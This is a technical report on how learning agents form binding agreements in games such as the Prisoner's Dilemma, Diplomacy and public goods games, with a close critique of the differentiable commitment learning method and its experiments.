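In the original game, Agent 1's expected payoff is 2y − x − 2, so Agent 1 gains by lowering x whatever Agent 2 does. In the commitment game, Agent 1 gains by raising x whenever y is above zero. This is the main reason to expect learning agents to move towards cooperation once they can make commitments.

But the incentive weakens as y falls. If Agent 2 almost never proposes cooperation, Agent 1 has almost nothing to learn from, and vice versa. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may miss the better equilibrium because they explore too little, so they add a training constraint, explained in the next section, that rewards mutually beneficial proposals. The calculation also assumes that the agents have already learned how to vote and how to act without an agreement, but in practice they learn both while they are learning what to propose.

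### Proposing one's own part or the whole plan

Sensible voters can get stuck on defection because each agent proposes only its own action, so neither can put mutual cooperation to a vote by itself. If Agent 1 could propose a plan for both, it would propose mutual cooperation, and Agent 2 would accept because −1 is better than −2. If both agents accept any plan that improves on the fallback, it would then no longer be an equilibrium for both to propose defection. However, the proposer could choose whichever acceptable plan suits it best, as with the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues. No single agent can do this when each proposes only its own part of the plan.

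Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use a protocol in which several agents propose complete plans at once. At each step, every player either offers a contract or declines to. An offer names a partner, an action for the partner, and an action that the player promises to take itself. If two players make identical offers, the contract binds them, and the environment prevents them from taking any other action. (Zhu and colleagues describe these offers as plans for all players, but each contract covers only two.)

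This protocol needs no separate vote, since naming a contract also counts as accepting it. An agent can also ask its partner for a specific action, which is impossible in the Markov commitment game. However, the agents must independently name the same contract. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four joint plans, so two agents choosing at random match a quarter of the time. Larger action sets make a chance match much rarer. If agents instead propose only their own parts, the proposals always combine into a complete plan, although it may be one that nobody wants.

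Hughes and colleagues let the agents see the offers from the previous step, so an agent can repeat or adjust an offer that failed to match. In the Markov commitment game, agents that reject a plan have to act before they can try another, and the rules do not require them to remember the rejected plan. Failed votes would do less harm if agents had several rounds of proposals before each action, but the agents would have more to learn.

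### Pairwise or group agreements

Two agents can sometimes gain from an agreement that harms everyone else. Hughes and colleagues show this with Gifting, a game in which each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1.

In a three-player game where players can discard chips or give them away, giving away a chip helps only the recipient, so selfish players discard everything and get 1/3 of the prize each. Two players that exchange chips can get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But each would rather receive a chip without giving one back, so they face a dilemma much like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Three independently trained agents learned to discard. When two of them could sign binding contracts, those two consistently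 shared the prize. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated during training, but they discarded less. Across 50 games played after training, players that signed more gifting contracts tended to finish with more chips.

The Markov commitment game would not allow these alliances, because the excluded player would vote against them. No plan could give all three players more than 1/3 each, since the prize is fixed. Requiring everyone's consent therefore protects outsiders, but it also rules out any agreement in a game where one player's gain is always another's loss. Designers who want to raise the group's total reward will usually want this protection, but those building agents to compete in such a game will not.

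The board game Diplomacy is a much larger test of pairwise agreements. Seven players move armies and fleets at the same time on a map of Europe, and a player's units can support each other or another player's units. A player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal moves per turn, so it cannot consider every plan. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave existing Diplomacy agents two protocols for making binding agreements about the next turn.

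In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract available to each pair of players is a peace agreement, which forbids either player from moving into the other's territory or helping anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both propose it. A player can be at peace with several others at once, and must then obey the restrictions of every agreement.

The Propose-Choose protocol allows more detailed agreements. Each player first proposes a contract to each other player, specifying exactly what both players' units will do. It then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received, and the contract binds if both parties choose it. A player that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer from someone else. The agents look for balanced contracts by estimating how much each contract would raise each party's chance of winning, and favouring those with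 a large product of the two gains. This rule is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in game theory to how two parties should divide a gain.

Agents with the Mutual Proposal protocol won up to 56% more often than agents that could not communicate. With Propose-Choose, which allows more detailed contracts, they won up to 2.49 times as often. Kramár and colleagues note, however, that a simple contract other than the peace contract used in Mutual Proposal might do better. In these experiments, the agents used fixed policies from earlier training and simulated what would happen under each contract. They did not learn to negotiate, so the results show the value of the agreements, but not whether learning agents would find them.

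Pairwise bargaining also makes it harder to judge an offer. In the Markov commitment game, one rejection sends everyone to the fallback, so an agent only has to compare the plan with the fallback. In Diplomacy, a player that turns down one partner may reach an agreement with another. The agents therefore also simulate the other negotiations and repeatedly update their estimates of what each player could get elsewhere. Extending either approach is difficult. Kramár and colleagues leave agreements among more than two players to future work, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with the number of players.

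### Simultaneous or turn-taking moves

Agents may not need a joint plan if they act in turn. Suppose Agent 1 moves first in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Agent 2 sees what it did. Without commitments, Agent 2 defects whatever Agent 1 does, so Agent 1 defects too. If Agent 2 commits in advance to cooperate whenever Agent 1 does, Agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Agent 1 therefore cooperates, and both agents get −1 instead of −2.

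De Jonge and Zhang's *Strategic negotiations for extensive-form games* (2020) covers games in which agents take turns. According to Zhu and colleagues, it uses unilateral commitments, whereas the Markov commitment game is meant for simultaneous moves and agreements among several agents. One agent's commitment can be enough when agents take turns because the second agent can respond to an action it has already seen, which is impossible when both move at the same time.

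The order in which agents commit can matter as much as the order in which they act. In *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015), players make voluntary, unconditional commitments in an order set by a mediator who doesn't know their payoffs. With two players, a certain type of order can always lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome. In the turn-taking Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Agent 2 only needs to rule out defecting after Agent 1 has cooperated. But the paper proves an impossibility result for four or more players. Unilateral commitments are therefore a simple option for two agents that move in turn, while larger groups and simultaneous moves strengthen the case for a joint vote.

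### How long a plan must be

A one-step plan can help only if every agent benefits within that step. Zhu and colleagues test this limit in a game they call purely conflicting. In the table, "yield" and "take" stand for the game's two actions.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 yields | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Agent 1 takes | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Taking is dominant because it brings 2 instead of 0 against an agent that yields, and 0 instead of −1 against an agent that takes. Without an agreement, both agents take and get 0. None of the four outcomes gives both agents more than 0, so for any one-step plan, at least one agent has no reason to accept.

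Yet the agents' interests partly align, because their total payoff is 1 when exactly one yields and 0 otherwise. They can share this gain by taking turns. If Agent 1 yields in the first step and Agent 2 in the second, each gets −1 once and 2 once, a net gain of 1 every two steps. If they alternate for the 16 steps that Zhu and colleagues use, each agent would gain 8 before discounting.

The plan has to cover both steps. If it covered only the first, Agent 2 would collect 2 and then refuse to yield, since it would lose 1 by yielding. Agent 1 can foresee this and would reject the plan. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition alone does not solve the problem if the agents know which step is the last.

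A longer plan is not always better. In a three-step rotation, the agent that yields first gets −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, the same as without a plan, while its partner gets 3. Each agent's reward for yielding needs to fall within the same plan as its sacrifice. With a discount factor of γ, yielding first in a two-step plan is worth −1 + 2γ, which is positive only if γ is above one half. At the experiment's value of 0.99, the agent that yields first gains 0.98 and its partner gains 1.01.

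Zhu and colleagues extended their method so that agents could propose and vote on several steps at once. The agents learned to alternate, and they earned much more over the 16 steps than agents trained independently, with a mediator, or with learned payments. This shows that learning agents can find a plan that requires each of them to make a temporary sacrifice. It is less clear why they did better than the alternatives, because both the training method and the form of commitment differed.

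Longer plans are also harder to find. A plan specifies one action per agent per step, so its description grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially. This game has four one-step joint plans, 16 two-step plans, and more than four billion 16-step plans. Only two of the two-step plans benefit both agents, and the agents have to coordinate on who yields first. If each proposes to yield first and take second, their actions match in both steps and neither gains.

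It may be best for agents to make plans just long enough for all of them to be better off, and renew them afterwards. In the conflicting game, eight two-step plans would achieve as much as one 16-step plan. In environments that change unpredictably, however, a fixed list of actions may become unsuitable before the plan ends. For larger environments, Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents could instead make contracts about broader features of the environment's state, or defer to a central agent that acts for the alliance.

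Some designs make a longer plan unnecessary. If agents can pay each other, the one that takes can give 1.5 to the one that yields, leaving both with 0.5 after a single step. A shared coin flip to decide who yields also gives each agent 0.5 on average. If each agent instead flips its own coin and yields half the time, each averages 0.25. For either kind of coin flip to work, the agents must vote before they see the result, and the environment must enforce the outcome. In the Markov commitment game, agents vote on specific actions, so the agent that lost the coin flip would reject the plan. Zhu and colleagues leave proposals that involve chance for future work.

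### Commitments that accumulate

In many human negotiations, parties build an agreement gradually from smaller deals that they cannot undo. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) models this process, drawing on interviews with humanitarian negotiators and accounts of climate conferences. Each player has a list of possible commitments, which all start at 0. A deal can change a commitment to 1, but nothing can change it back.

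Players take turns proposing deals. The proposer picks one partner and offers a deal that adds at most two new commitments for each of them, and the partner accepts or rejects it. The commitments advance goals that some players may value and others may dislike. A goal can be linear, so that each required commitment contributes equally, or all-or-nothing, so that it counts only when every required commitment is in place. Players receive their payoffs only at the end.

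Accumulating commitments let agents reach a large agreement without having to vote on all of it. They also let an agent make a sacrifice now for the sake of a later deal, but that deal may never come, and the agent cannot take its commitment back. In the Markov commitment game, a bad one-step plan binds the agents only for that step, though its effects on the environment may last longer.

Voting also becomes harder, because the value of a deal depends on the deals that follow. Benac and colleagues illustrate this with a "poison pill". Two players can each gain 30 if both make a certain commitment. The proposer adds a further commitment by its partner, which would increase the proposer's gain by 10 and reduce the partner's by 25. The partner would still gain 5 from the whole package, so it accepts if it considers only the immediate payoff. If it refused, it could gain 30 from a later deal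 without the extra commitment, since the proposer wants that deal too. In the last round, no later deal is possible, so the partner would do better to accept.

Benac and colleagues compare three ways of estimating what a deal is worth. A myopic agent counts only the payoff from the commitments made so far. An optimistic agent assumes it will eventually achieve every goal it values, so it judges a deal only by the harm the deal adds. A pessimistic agent assumes others will complete the harmful goals they have no reason to avoid, so it focuses on securing gains. The table shows the average change in the players' total payoff, compared with no negotiation, in games where their interests often conflict.

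| Agents' estimate | Balanced payoffs | Mostly harmful goals, with poison pills | Mostly beneficial goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | +14 | −13 | +47 |
| Optimistic | −14 | +12 | −261 |
| Pessimistic | −34 | −197 | +54 |

No estimate works best everywhere, and several leave the players worse off in total than if they had never negotiated. (The figure of −261 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 240.) Besides poor estimates, a likely reason is that only two players need to agree to a deal, even when it advances a goal that harms the others. A vote by everyone affected would prevent this but would also make small deals harder to make.

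Benac and colleagues also trained agents with two reinforcement learning methods on a set of five-player games. Both methods reduced the total payoff by about 45 compared with no negotiation, while myopic agents raised it by about 8. Learning was probably difficult partly because the agents received no reward until the end of a long series of deals. However, the agents trained with one of the methods, proximal policy optimization, had played only 250 games, so the result is weak evidence of what longer training could achieve.

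## Training agents so that agreements form

The Markov commitment game makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. Agents that learn by trial and error could end up in either. Agreements tend to form because learning at each stage of the game changes which action is best at the stage before it. Agents learn to defect when there is no agreement, which makes a good plan worth accepting. Once agents accept good plans and refuse bad ones, cooperation becomes worth proposing. Learning can stall at any of these steps, so the training method matters.

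### Working backwards from the fallback

Without an agreement, the agents play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so both fallback policies move towards defection, and eventually each agent gets a payoff of −2 when a vote fails.

Accepting mutual cooperation then gives an agent −1 if its partner also accepts and −2 otherwise, while rejecting always gives −2. Accepting therefore weakly dominates rejecting, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Likewise, rejecting weakly dominates accepting when the agent would be the only one to cooperate. If both agents vote this way, proposing cooperation also weakly dominates proposing defection, as the previous section showed.

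Learners that explore will shift toward proposing and accepting cooperation even when doing so is only weakly dominant. As long as the partner sometimes does both, an agent that tries them will occasionally earn more and never earn less.

Saijo, Okano and Yamakawa (2015), in *The approval mechanism experiment*, apply this reasoning to a similar game for human players. Two players announce their choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each then approves or rejects the other's choice. If either rejects, both get the payoff from mutual defection. Discarding weakly dominated options at the approval stage, and then at the choice stage, leaves only cooperation. Neither Nash equilibrium nor subgame-perfect equilibrium singles out cooperation, as *Approval mechanism to solve prisoner's dilemma* notes. In the experiment, people cooperated 90% of the time in the first round and about 93% over 19 rounds.

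Learning agents have a harder task than the players in the approval game, where a rejection automatically produces the mutual-defection payoff. In the Markov commitment game, agents must learn to defect after a failed vote. They also learn all three policies at once, so their policies for the later stages are still changing while they learn the earlier ones.

### Voting while the fallback is still changing

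As the previous section showed, Agent 1 gains from agreeing to cooperate only if z, the probability that Agent 2 cooperates without an agreement, is below one half. This assumes that Agent 1 has already learned to defect without an agreement. If it still cooperates with probability w, its expected fallback payoff is 2z − w − 2, and its gain from agreeing is

1 + w − 2z.

When both agents learn at the same pace, w equals z and the gain is 1 − z. This is positive unless both always cooperate without an agreement, so both have a reason to accept mutual cooperation from the start. The gain can be negative if one agent learns much faster. If Agent 1 already defects every time while Agent 2 still cooperates 60% of the time, Agent 1 loses 0.2 by agreeing. It does better to refuse until Agent 2 cooperates less than 50% of the time.

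The table shows what an agent gains if each plan goes ahead, first when both fallback policies are random and then when both agents defect without an agreement.

| Plan | Payoff | Gain over random fallback (−1.5) | Gain over mutual defection (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 0 | +1.5 | +2 |
| Only this agent cooperates | −3 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Both defect | −2 | −0.5 | 0 |

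The first three gains have the same sign in both columns, so agents can start learning how to vote on these plans before their fallback policies have settled. The fourth gain shrinks to zero, so the vote on mutual defection no longer matters.

### Why proposals may get worse before they improve

Proposals are harder to learn, because proposing cooperation raises an agent's reward only when agents accept good plans more often than bad ones. Suppose both agents initially accept every plan half the time. Any plan then goes ahead with probability 1/4, regardless of its content. Proposing cooperation instead of defection lowers an agent's reward by 1 whenever the plan goes ahead, or by 1/4 on average. Selfish agents should therefore start by proposing cooperation less often.

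The incentive reverses once the votes are good enough. Suppose both agents defect without an agreement, and each votes in its own interest with probability v. If the partner proposes cooperation with probability y, proposing cooperation is better when

v > (1 + y) / (1 + 2y).

The agents need to vote correctly more than 75% of the time when y is 0.5, and more than 81% of the time if y has fallen to 0.3. So if agents are slow to learn to vote, their proposals may deteriorate, which makes recovery harder. One precaution is to train agents to vote before training them to propose, much as MOCA has agents learn to act under contracts before they propose any.

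Zhu and colleagues' training curves are broadly consistent with this account. Fallback cooperation is plotted between 0 and 0.5 and ends at 0, so z stays below one half for essentially all of training. The plot for proposing cooperation runs from 0.3 to 1, which suggests that proposals dipped before they recovered. The plot for accepting mutual cooperation runs from 0.5 to 1. The plot for accepting a plan in which only the agent itself cooperates extends to 0.8, which is higher than the argument predicts, so in at least one version of the method, agents seem to have accepted exploitation quite often before they learned to refuse it.

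### How differentiable commitment learning works

Zhu and colleagues developed differentiable commitment learning (DCL) to train agents in Markov commitment games. Each agent maximises its own expected return but also calculates how its proposals affect the other agents' votes.

Each agent i first learns a value estimate Qⁱ(s, a), the return it can expect if the agents take the joint action a in state s and then follow their current policies. It does this by minimising the squared error between the estimate and the returns it observes. The estimate needs no information about proposals or votes, since rewards don't depend on them directly.

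An agent can therefore compare a plan with the fallback at every step, even though only one of them is carried out. If m is the joint proposal and a is a joint action drawn from the fallback policies, its estimated gain from agreement is

G = Qⁱ(s, m) − Qⁱ(s, a).

Zhu and colleagues argue that using joint actions avoids a common problem in multi-agent learning, in which an agent's environment seems to change whenever the other agents learn. This is true in the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, where Qⁱ is the payoff table and stays fixed. In longer games, Qⁱ still depends on how everyone will behave later, so using joint actions reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

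The policy updates build on a standard rule called the score-function method, or REINFORCE. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) gives its form for policies that turn adjustable numbers, one for each action, into probabilities. After an action with return R, the number for that action changes in proportion to R times one minus the action's probability. Actions followed by high returns become more likely relative to the rest. The direction that makes an action more likely is usually written ∇log π.

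Let U be 1 if every agent accepts and 0 otherwise, and let U₋ᵢ be 1 if every agent except i accepts. The value of what actually happens is then

W = U Qⁱ(s, m) + (1 − U) Qⁱ(s, a).

DCL updates each policy in the direction of an average over sampled steps, written E below. Each ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of the policy being updated.

**Fallback policy:** E[(1 − U) Qⁱ(s, a) ∇log πⁱ(aⁱ | s)]

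An agent learns how to act without an agreement only from steps in which the vote fails. Votes fail often early in training, since two agents that vote at random reject three plans in four. Once agents always agree, the fallback policy stops changing and the value estimates for fallback actions get no new data. The comparison with the fallback may then become unreliable in states that agents reach only after a long series of agreements.

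**Acceptance policy:** E[W ∇log ψⁱ(cⁱ | s, m) + G U₋ᵢ ∇cⁱ]

Here cⁱ is agent i's vote. The first term makes votes more likely when good outcomes follow them. The second raises the probability of accepting when the plan is better than the fallback and all the other agents have accepted.

**Proposal policy:** E[W (∇log φⁱ(mⁱ | s) + Σⱼ ∇log ψʲ(cʲ | s, m)) + G Σⱼ U₋ⱼ ∇cʲ]

The first part makes proposals more likely when good outcomes follow them. The sums run over all agents, including agent i, and measure how a small change in i's proposal would change each agent's vote. An agent that proposes defection can therefore learn that its partner would be more likely to accept a proposal to cooperate.

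DCL differs from the opponent-aware training mentioned earlier, in which agents learned tit-for-tat. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes that method as differentiating through one step of the other agent's learning. A DCL agent instead differentiates through its partner's current vote, so it accounts for how the partner will respond to a proposal but not for how the partner's policy will change as a result.

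### Differentiating through a yes-or-no vote

A vote is either 0 or 1, so a small change in a proposal usually leaves the vote unchanged, and the vote's derivative is zero or undefined. DCL avoids this problem with the Gumbel-Softmax technique, which replaces the vote with a smooth approximation during training.

To draw a vote at random, a program can add random noise of a particular kind (Gumbel noise) to the logarithm of each option's probability and pick the option with the highest total. Gumbel-Softmax replaces this last step with a weighted mixture:

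weight of option k = exp((log pₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σₗ exp((log pₗ + gₗ) / τ).

Here pₖ is the option's probability, gₖ is its noise, and τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one option, so the mixture resembles a real vote but its derivatives are erratic. Raising the temperature makes the derivatives smoother but the mixture less like a vote. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues start at a temperature of 10 and lower it to 1. They apply the same technique to proposals, so that agents can calculate the effect of slightly changing what they propose.

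### Training with or without access to other agents

In the centralized version of DCL, each agent can use the other agents' actual policies during training. This is realistic when one developer trains all the agents, but competing companies are unlikely to share their models.

In the decentralized version, each agent keeps its own estimates of every other agent's three policies and value function. The published algorithm fits the estimated value functions to the other agents' returns, so each agent still has to observe everyone's rewards, as well as their proposals, votes and actions.

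The algorithm also updates its estimates of the other agents' policies as if those agents were learning by DCL, rather than fitting the estimates directly to the agents' choices. This is reasonable when everyone uses the same method, as in the experiments, but the estimates could be badly wrong for a partner that learns differently or has stopped learning. A designer who expects unfamiliar partners could instead train a model to predict their votes from past votes.

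### Counting the same influence more than once

The update rules appear to count the effect of votes more than once. To derive them, Zhu and colleagues write the expected return as a sum over all possible votes, each weighted by its probability. Changing an agent's acceptance policy changes these probabilities, but not whether a given set of votes is unanimous. They nevertheless apply the product rule to both, which adds the terms containing ∇c.

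Either term alone would be enough to train the acceptance policy. The score-function term averages to the correct incentive, which is the gain from the plan multiplied by the probability that all the other agents accept. The ∇c term has the same average if the smooth vote is a good approximation. Using both doubles the correct update without changing its direction, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

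The error matters more for proposals. The score-function term for the proposal already includes the effect on votes, because the agents vote after seeing the proposal and the outcome depends on how they vote. The other two terms each add this effect again, so DCL counts a proposal's effect on acceptance three times but its effect on the agent's payoff under the plan only once.

This helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents vote correctly and defect when there is no agreement, the true incentive to propose cooperation is y, the probability that the partner proposes it too. Under the same assumption about smooth approximations, the DCL update is at least three times as strong, which may explain some of the method's speed.

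In other games, counting acceptance three times could lead agents to settle for too little. Suppose an agent can propose a modest plan that gains it 1 and that its partner always accepts, or an ambitious plan that gains it 3 and that its partner accepts half the time. The ambitious plan is worth 1.5 on average, so a selfish agent should prefer it. With this weighting, the agent moves towards the modest plan from any starting point.

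These calculations take the published formulas literally, but the software may handle the terms differently. Zhu and colleagues describe their gradients as unbiased, but the formulas give biased gradients if the added terms have any effect. The score-function term is worth trying alone because it gives an agent the correct incentive on average, although its estimates may be noisier.

This also means that, in principle, agreements do not depend on DCL. On average, training would push an ordinary policy gradient learner in the Markov commitment game just as strongly towards proposing cooperation, because its rewards already reflect how its partner votes.

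### Why agreement may never start

An agent's vote matters only when all the others accept. With two agents that vote at random, this happens half the time. With ten, the other nine all accept with probability

(1/2)⁹ = 1/512.

The average incentive to accept a good plan is therefore 256 times weaker with ten agents than with two. In a batch of 512 steps, an agent's vote would be decisive once on average, and in more than a third of batches it would never be decisive. In the other steps, the agent's reward does not depend on its vote, but random variation in that reward still adds noise to the score-function update.

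*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) proves that the probability of a policy gradient step going in the right direction can fall exponentially with the number of agents. In its example, each agent picks one of two actions at random, and they earn a reward only if they all pick the same one. The agents have no conflict of interest, so the difficulty comes from coordination, not selfishness.

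Progress speeds up once it begins, because when one agent accepts more often, the others' votes are more likely to be decisive. If all ten agents accept 80% of the time, each vote is decisive 13% of the time. If they accept 90% of the time, this rises to 39%. One remedy is therefore to start agents with a high probability of accepting, but they may also accept harmful plans at first, which would teach the agents proposing those plans that exploitation works. A safer option may be to begin with a few agents and add more as they learn, or to train agents to vote on randomly drawn plans before they make any proposals.

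Differentiating through votes does not remove the problem, because the ∇c terms are also zero unless the other agents accept. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that groups of ten reach agreement almost every time. The next section describes their experiment.

### The incentive-compatible constraint

To help agents find good plans, Zhu and colleagues add what they call incentive-compatible constraints. These require the agents' proposals to be at least as good as the fallback, on average, for every agent:

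E[Qⁱ(s, m)] ≥ E[Qⁱ(s, a)] for every agent i.

Agents can always satisfy this constraint by proposing exactly what they would do without an agreement. When proposals fall short for any agent, the method adds up the shortfalls and adjusts every agent's proposal policy to reduce the total. Zhu and colleagues multiply this adjustment by a weight λ, which they set to 1 to apply the constraint and 0 to remove it. The constraint does not affect votes or fallback actions.

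In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both agents propose cooperation with probability x and cooperate with probability z without an agreement. The proposals are worth x − 2 to each agent and the fallback is worth z − 2, so the constraint requires x to be at least z. If x is lower, both agents have a shortfall. An agent that proposes cooperation more often raises its partner's expected payoff at a rate of 2 and lowers its own at a rate of 1, so the net push towards cooperation is 1. This outweighs the loss of 1/4 that discourages cooperative proposals when agents vote at random. The constraint can therefore limit the early dip in cooperative proposals, which may explain why Zhu and colleagues found that agents converged faster with it.

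The constraint is less useful once agents are stuck. If both agents always propose defection and also defect without an agreement, their proposals are exactly as good as the fallback, so the constraint is satisfied and gives them no reason to change.

The published algorithm differs from the formula in the main text in two ways that affect how strong the constraint is. First, it compares individual proposals with individual fallback actions, while the formula compares averages. If both agents propose cooperation half the time and would otherwise defect, their proposals satisfy the constraint on average, but the algorithm still penalises the half of them in which one agent exploits the other. Second, it applies the learning rate to the ordinary update but not to the constraint. With the published learning rate of 0.0004 and λ set to 1, this would give the constraint 2,500 times as much weight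 as the agent's own return. The formula gives them equal weight, so this may be a mistake in the pseudocode and is worth checking before reusing the method.

### Whether the agents remain self-interested

The constraint makes an agent's proposals depend on the other agents' returns, so constrained agents may no longer be self-interested. Zhu and colleagues argue that they still are, because each agent can reject any plan that doesn't benefit it. Being able to reject plans protects an agent from ending up worse off than it would be without an agreement, but a self-interested agent would also seek the best agreement it can get.

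The constraint changes Agent 1's behaviour even when its partner would accept any plan. Suppose Agent 2 always proposes cooperation, accepts every plan, and would get −2 without an agreement. A selfish Agent 1 would always propose defection and get 0, leaving Agent 2 with −3. Under the constraint, Agent 1 has to propose cooperation at least half the time to keep Agent 2's average from falling below −2. Below that point, with λ set to 1, the constraint pushes Agent 1 towards cooperation with a strength of 2, while its own interest pulls it towards defection with a strength of 1. Agent 1 therefore settles on proposing cooperation half the time and gets −0.5, half a point less than if it were selfish.

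The constraint reduces an agent's reward only a little when its partner votes sensibly, because the partner would reject most of the proposals that the constraint discourages. Constrained agents are selfish when they vote and partly considerate when they propose, and their consideration matters mainly with partners that are naive or still learning. Designers may well want this behaviour. But if they need to know how purely selfish agents would act, they should train without the constraint and test the agents against a partner that accepts everything. Zhu and colleagues discuss only the opposite case, a partner that always proposes defection, and infer from the learned votes that their agents would refuse its plans.

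The results without the constraint are better evidence that self-interest is enough, because those agents' only objective was their own return and they still learned to cooperate, though more slowly. However, the proposal update gives extra weight to acceptance, so even these agents may have been more accommodating than purely selfish ones.

### Experiments with two agents

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with three existing methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a longer game on a grid, running each method with 10 random seeds for 10,000 training iterations.

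The grid game has four positions in a row, and the two agents start at opposite ends. At each of 16 steps, an agent moves one position towards the other's starting point or one position back. An agent that tries to move back from its own end stays where it is. At every step, each agent earns 1 for each position it has advanced and loses 2 for each its partner has advanced. If both stay at their own ends, each gets 0 per step. If both cross to the far end, each gets −3, and if only one crosses, it gets 3 and its partner gets −6. Advancing is dominant, as defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents now have to keep reaching agreements as their positions change.

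| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| DCL, centralized or decentralized | Mutual cooperation | Cooperation, with returns near 0 |
| Mediator without constraints | Second-best result | No stable cooperation |
| Mediator with constraints | Settles on neither cooperation nor defection | No stable cooperation |
| Learned payments (MOCA) | Mutual defection | No stable cooperation |
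| Independent training | Mutual defection | No stable cooperation |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, decentralized agents fluctuated more before they settled, probably because their early estimates of each other were poor. They still learned to cooperate, which suggests that agents don't need access to each other's policies to do so, at least when both learn in the same way.

### Whether the comparison was fair

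All the methods used the same network size, learning rates and number of iterations. But they did not all have the same opportunity to cooperate, so the results are better evidence about the commitment stage than about DCL as a way of training agents to use it.

The independent agents played without any proposals or votes. Defection is the dominant strategy in that game, so they were bound to fail, and their failure doesn't show how they would have learned in a Markov commitment game. A fairer test would give independent learners the same proposals and votes. If they also learned to cooperate, the rules of the game would explain most of the cooperation.

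MOCA could change the agents' incentives, but Zhu and colleagues did not choose a set of contracts suited to the game, and they give this as a reason it failed. When Christoffersen and colleagues chose suitable contracts, MOCA reached the best joint outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DCL has the advantage of needing no hand-written contracts, but these results do not show that payments are less effective once a designer has written the contracts.

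The mediator comparison is closer, since Zhu and colleagues used the code released by Ivanov and colleagues, and the mediator could act for the agents. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the constrained version failed because of inaccurate value estimates and constraint weights that kept changing. Ivanov and colleagues had obtained high rates of delegation and cooperation in the same type of game, so the settings may also have contributed to the failure.

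The published settings also list an exploration bonus, which rewards unpredictable behaviour, for DCL and the mediator but not for MOCA or independent training. Such a bonus would not have helped independent agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it might have helped MOCA find a contract that both agents would accept.

The experiments vary the constraint and the agents' access to each other's policies, but Zhu and colleagues report no version in which agents make proposals and vote without differentiating through each other's votes. It is therefore unclear how much this differentiation, which gives DCL its name, contributes.

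## Agreements among many agents and free riding within them

When two agents agree to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither can stop cooperating and still benefit, because its partner would reject the new plan. In a larger group, an agent can sometimes benefit from what the others contribute without contributing itself, because the others may prefer going ahead without it to having no agreement. This is called free riding. A free rider can propose to contribute nothing and then vote for the plan. Automatic execution doesn't prevent this, because the free rider breaks no promise.

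### Results with up to ten agents

Zhu and colleagues trained groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents in a public goods game with a benefit factor of 1.5, so each unit contributed to a shared pool becomes 1.5 units. Each agent does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. All groups used DCL with the incentive-compatible constraint, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

The agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals at every group size. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method scales well, although the running time rose from 4 hours with two agents to 32 with ten. But the agreement rate measures only how often agents accept a plan, not how many contribute under it. Social welfare fell from within 1% of the maximum with two or three agents to about 80% of the maximum with five and 73% with ten.

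Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this gap, so the explanation here is this report's own, calculated from their published figures. It assumes that each agent contributes either 0 or 1 and the agents share the pool equally. The printed reward formula does not divide the pool by the number of agents. Taken literally, it would give an agent back 1.5 for every unit it contributed, so no agent would have a reason to free ride, and two contributors would earn 4 together. With an equal split they earn 1.0 together, which is close to the reported 0.997.

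### The smallest profitable group

Suppose k out of N agents contribute. Every agent receives 1.5k/N from the pool, and each contributor has paid 1, so a contributor gets

1.5k/N − 1.

Without an agreement, nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. A contributor therefore gains from the plan only if k is greater than N/1.5. The size of the smallest profitable group is the lowest whole number above N/1.5. Each contribution adds 0.5 to social welfare.

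| Agents | Agreement rate | Reported welfare | Welfare if all contribute | Smallest profitable group | Welfare with that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 ± 0.004 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 ± 0.002 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 ± 0.143 | 5.0 | 7 | 3.5 |

With five agents, each gets 0.5 if all of them contribute. If one proposes to contribute nothing, the other four still get 0.2 each, so they accept the plan, and the free rider gets 1.2. If a second agent withdraws, the three remaining contributors would get −0.1 each, so they reject the plan and everyone gets 0. The second agent would lose 0.2 by withdrawing, so four agents keep contributing. With ten agents, three can withdraw before the rest refuse. The seven contributors then get 0.05 each, and the three free riders get 1.05 each.

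Voting doesn't prevent this. The four contributors would like the fifth agent to contribute too, but once it has proposed nothing, each of them loses 0.2 by voting against the plan. The incentive-compatible constraint doesn't prevent it either, because these plans leave everyone better off than the fallback would.

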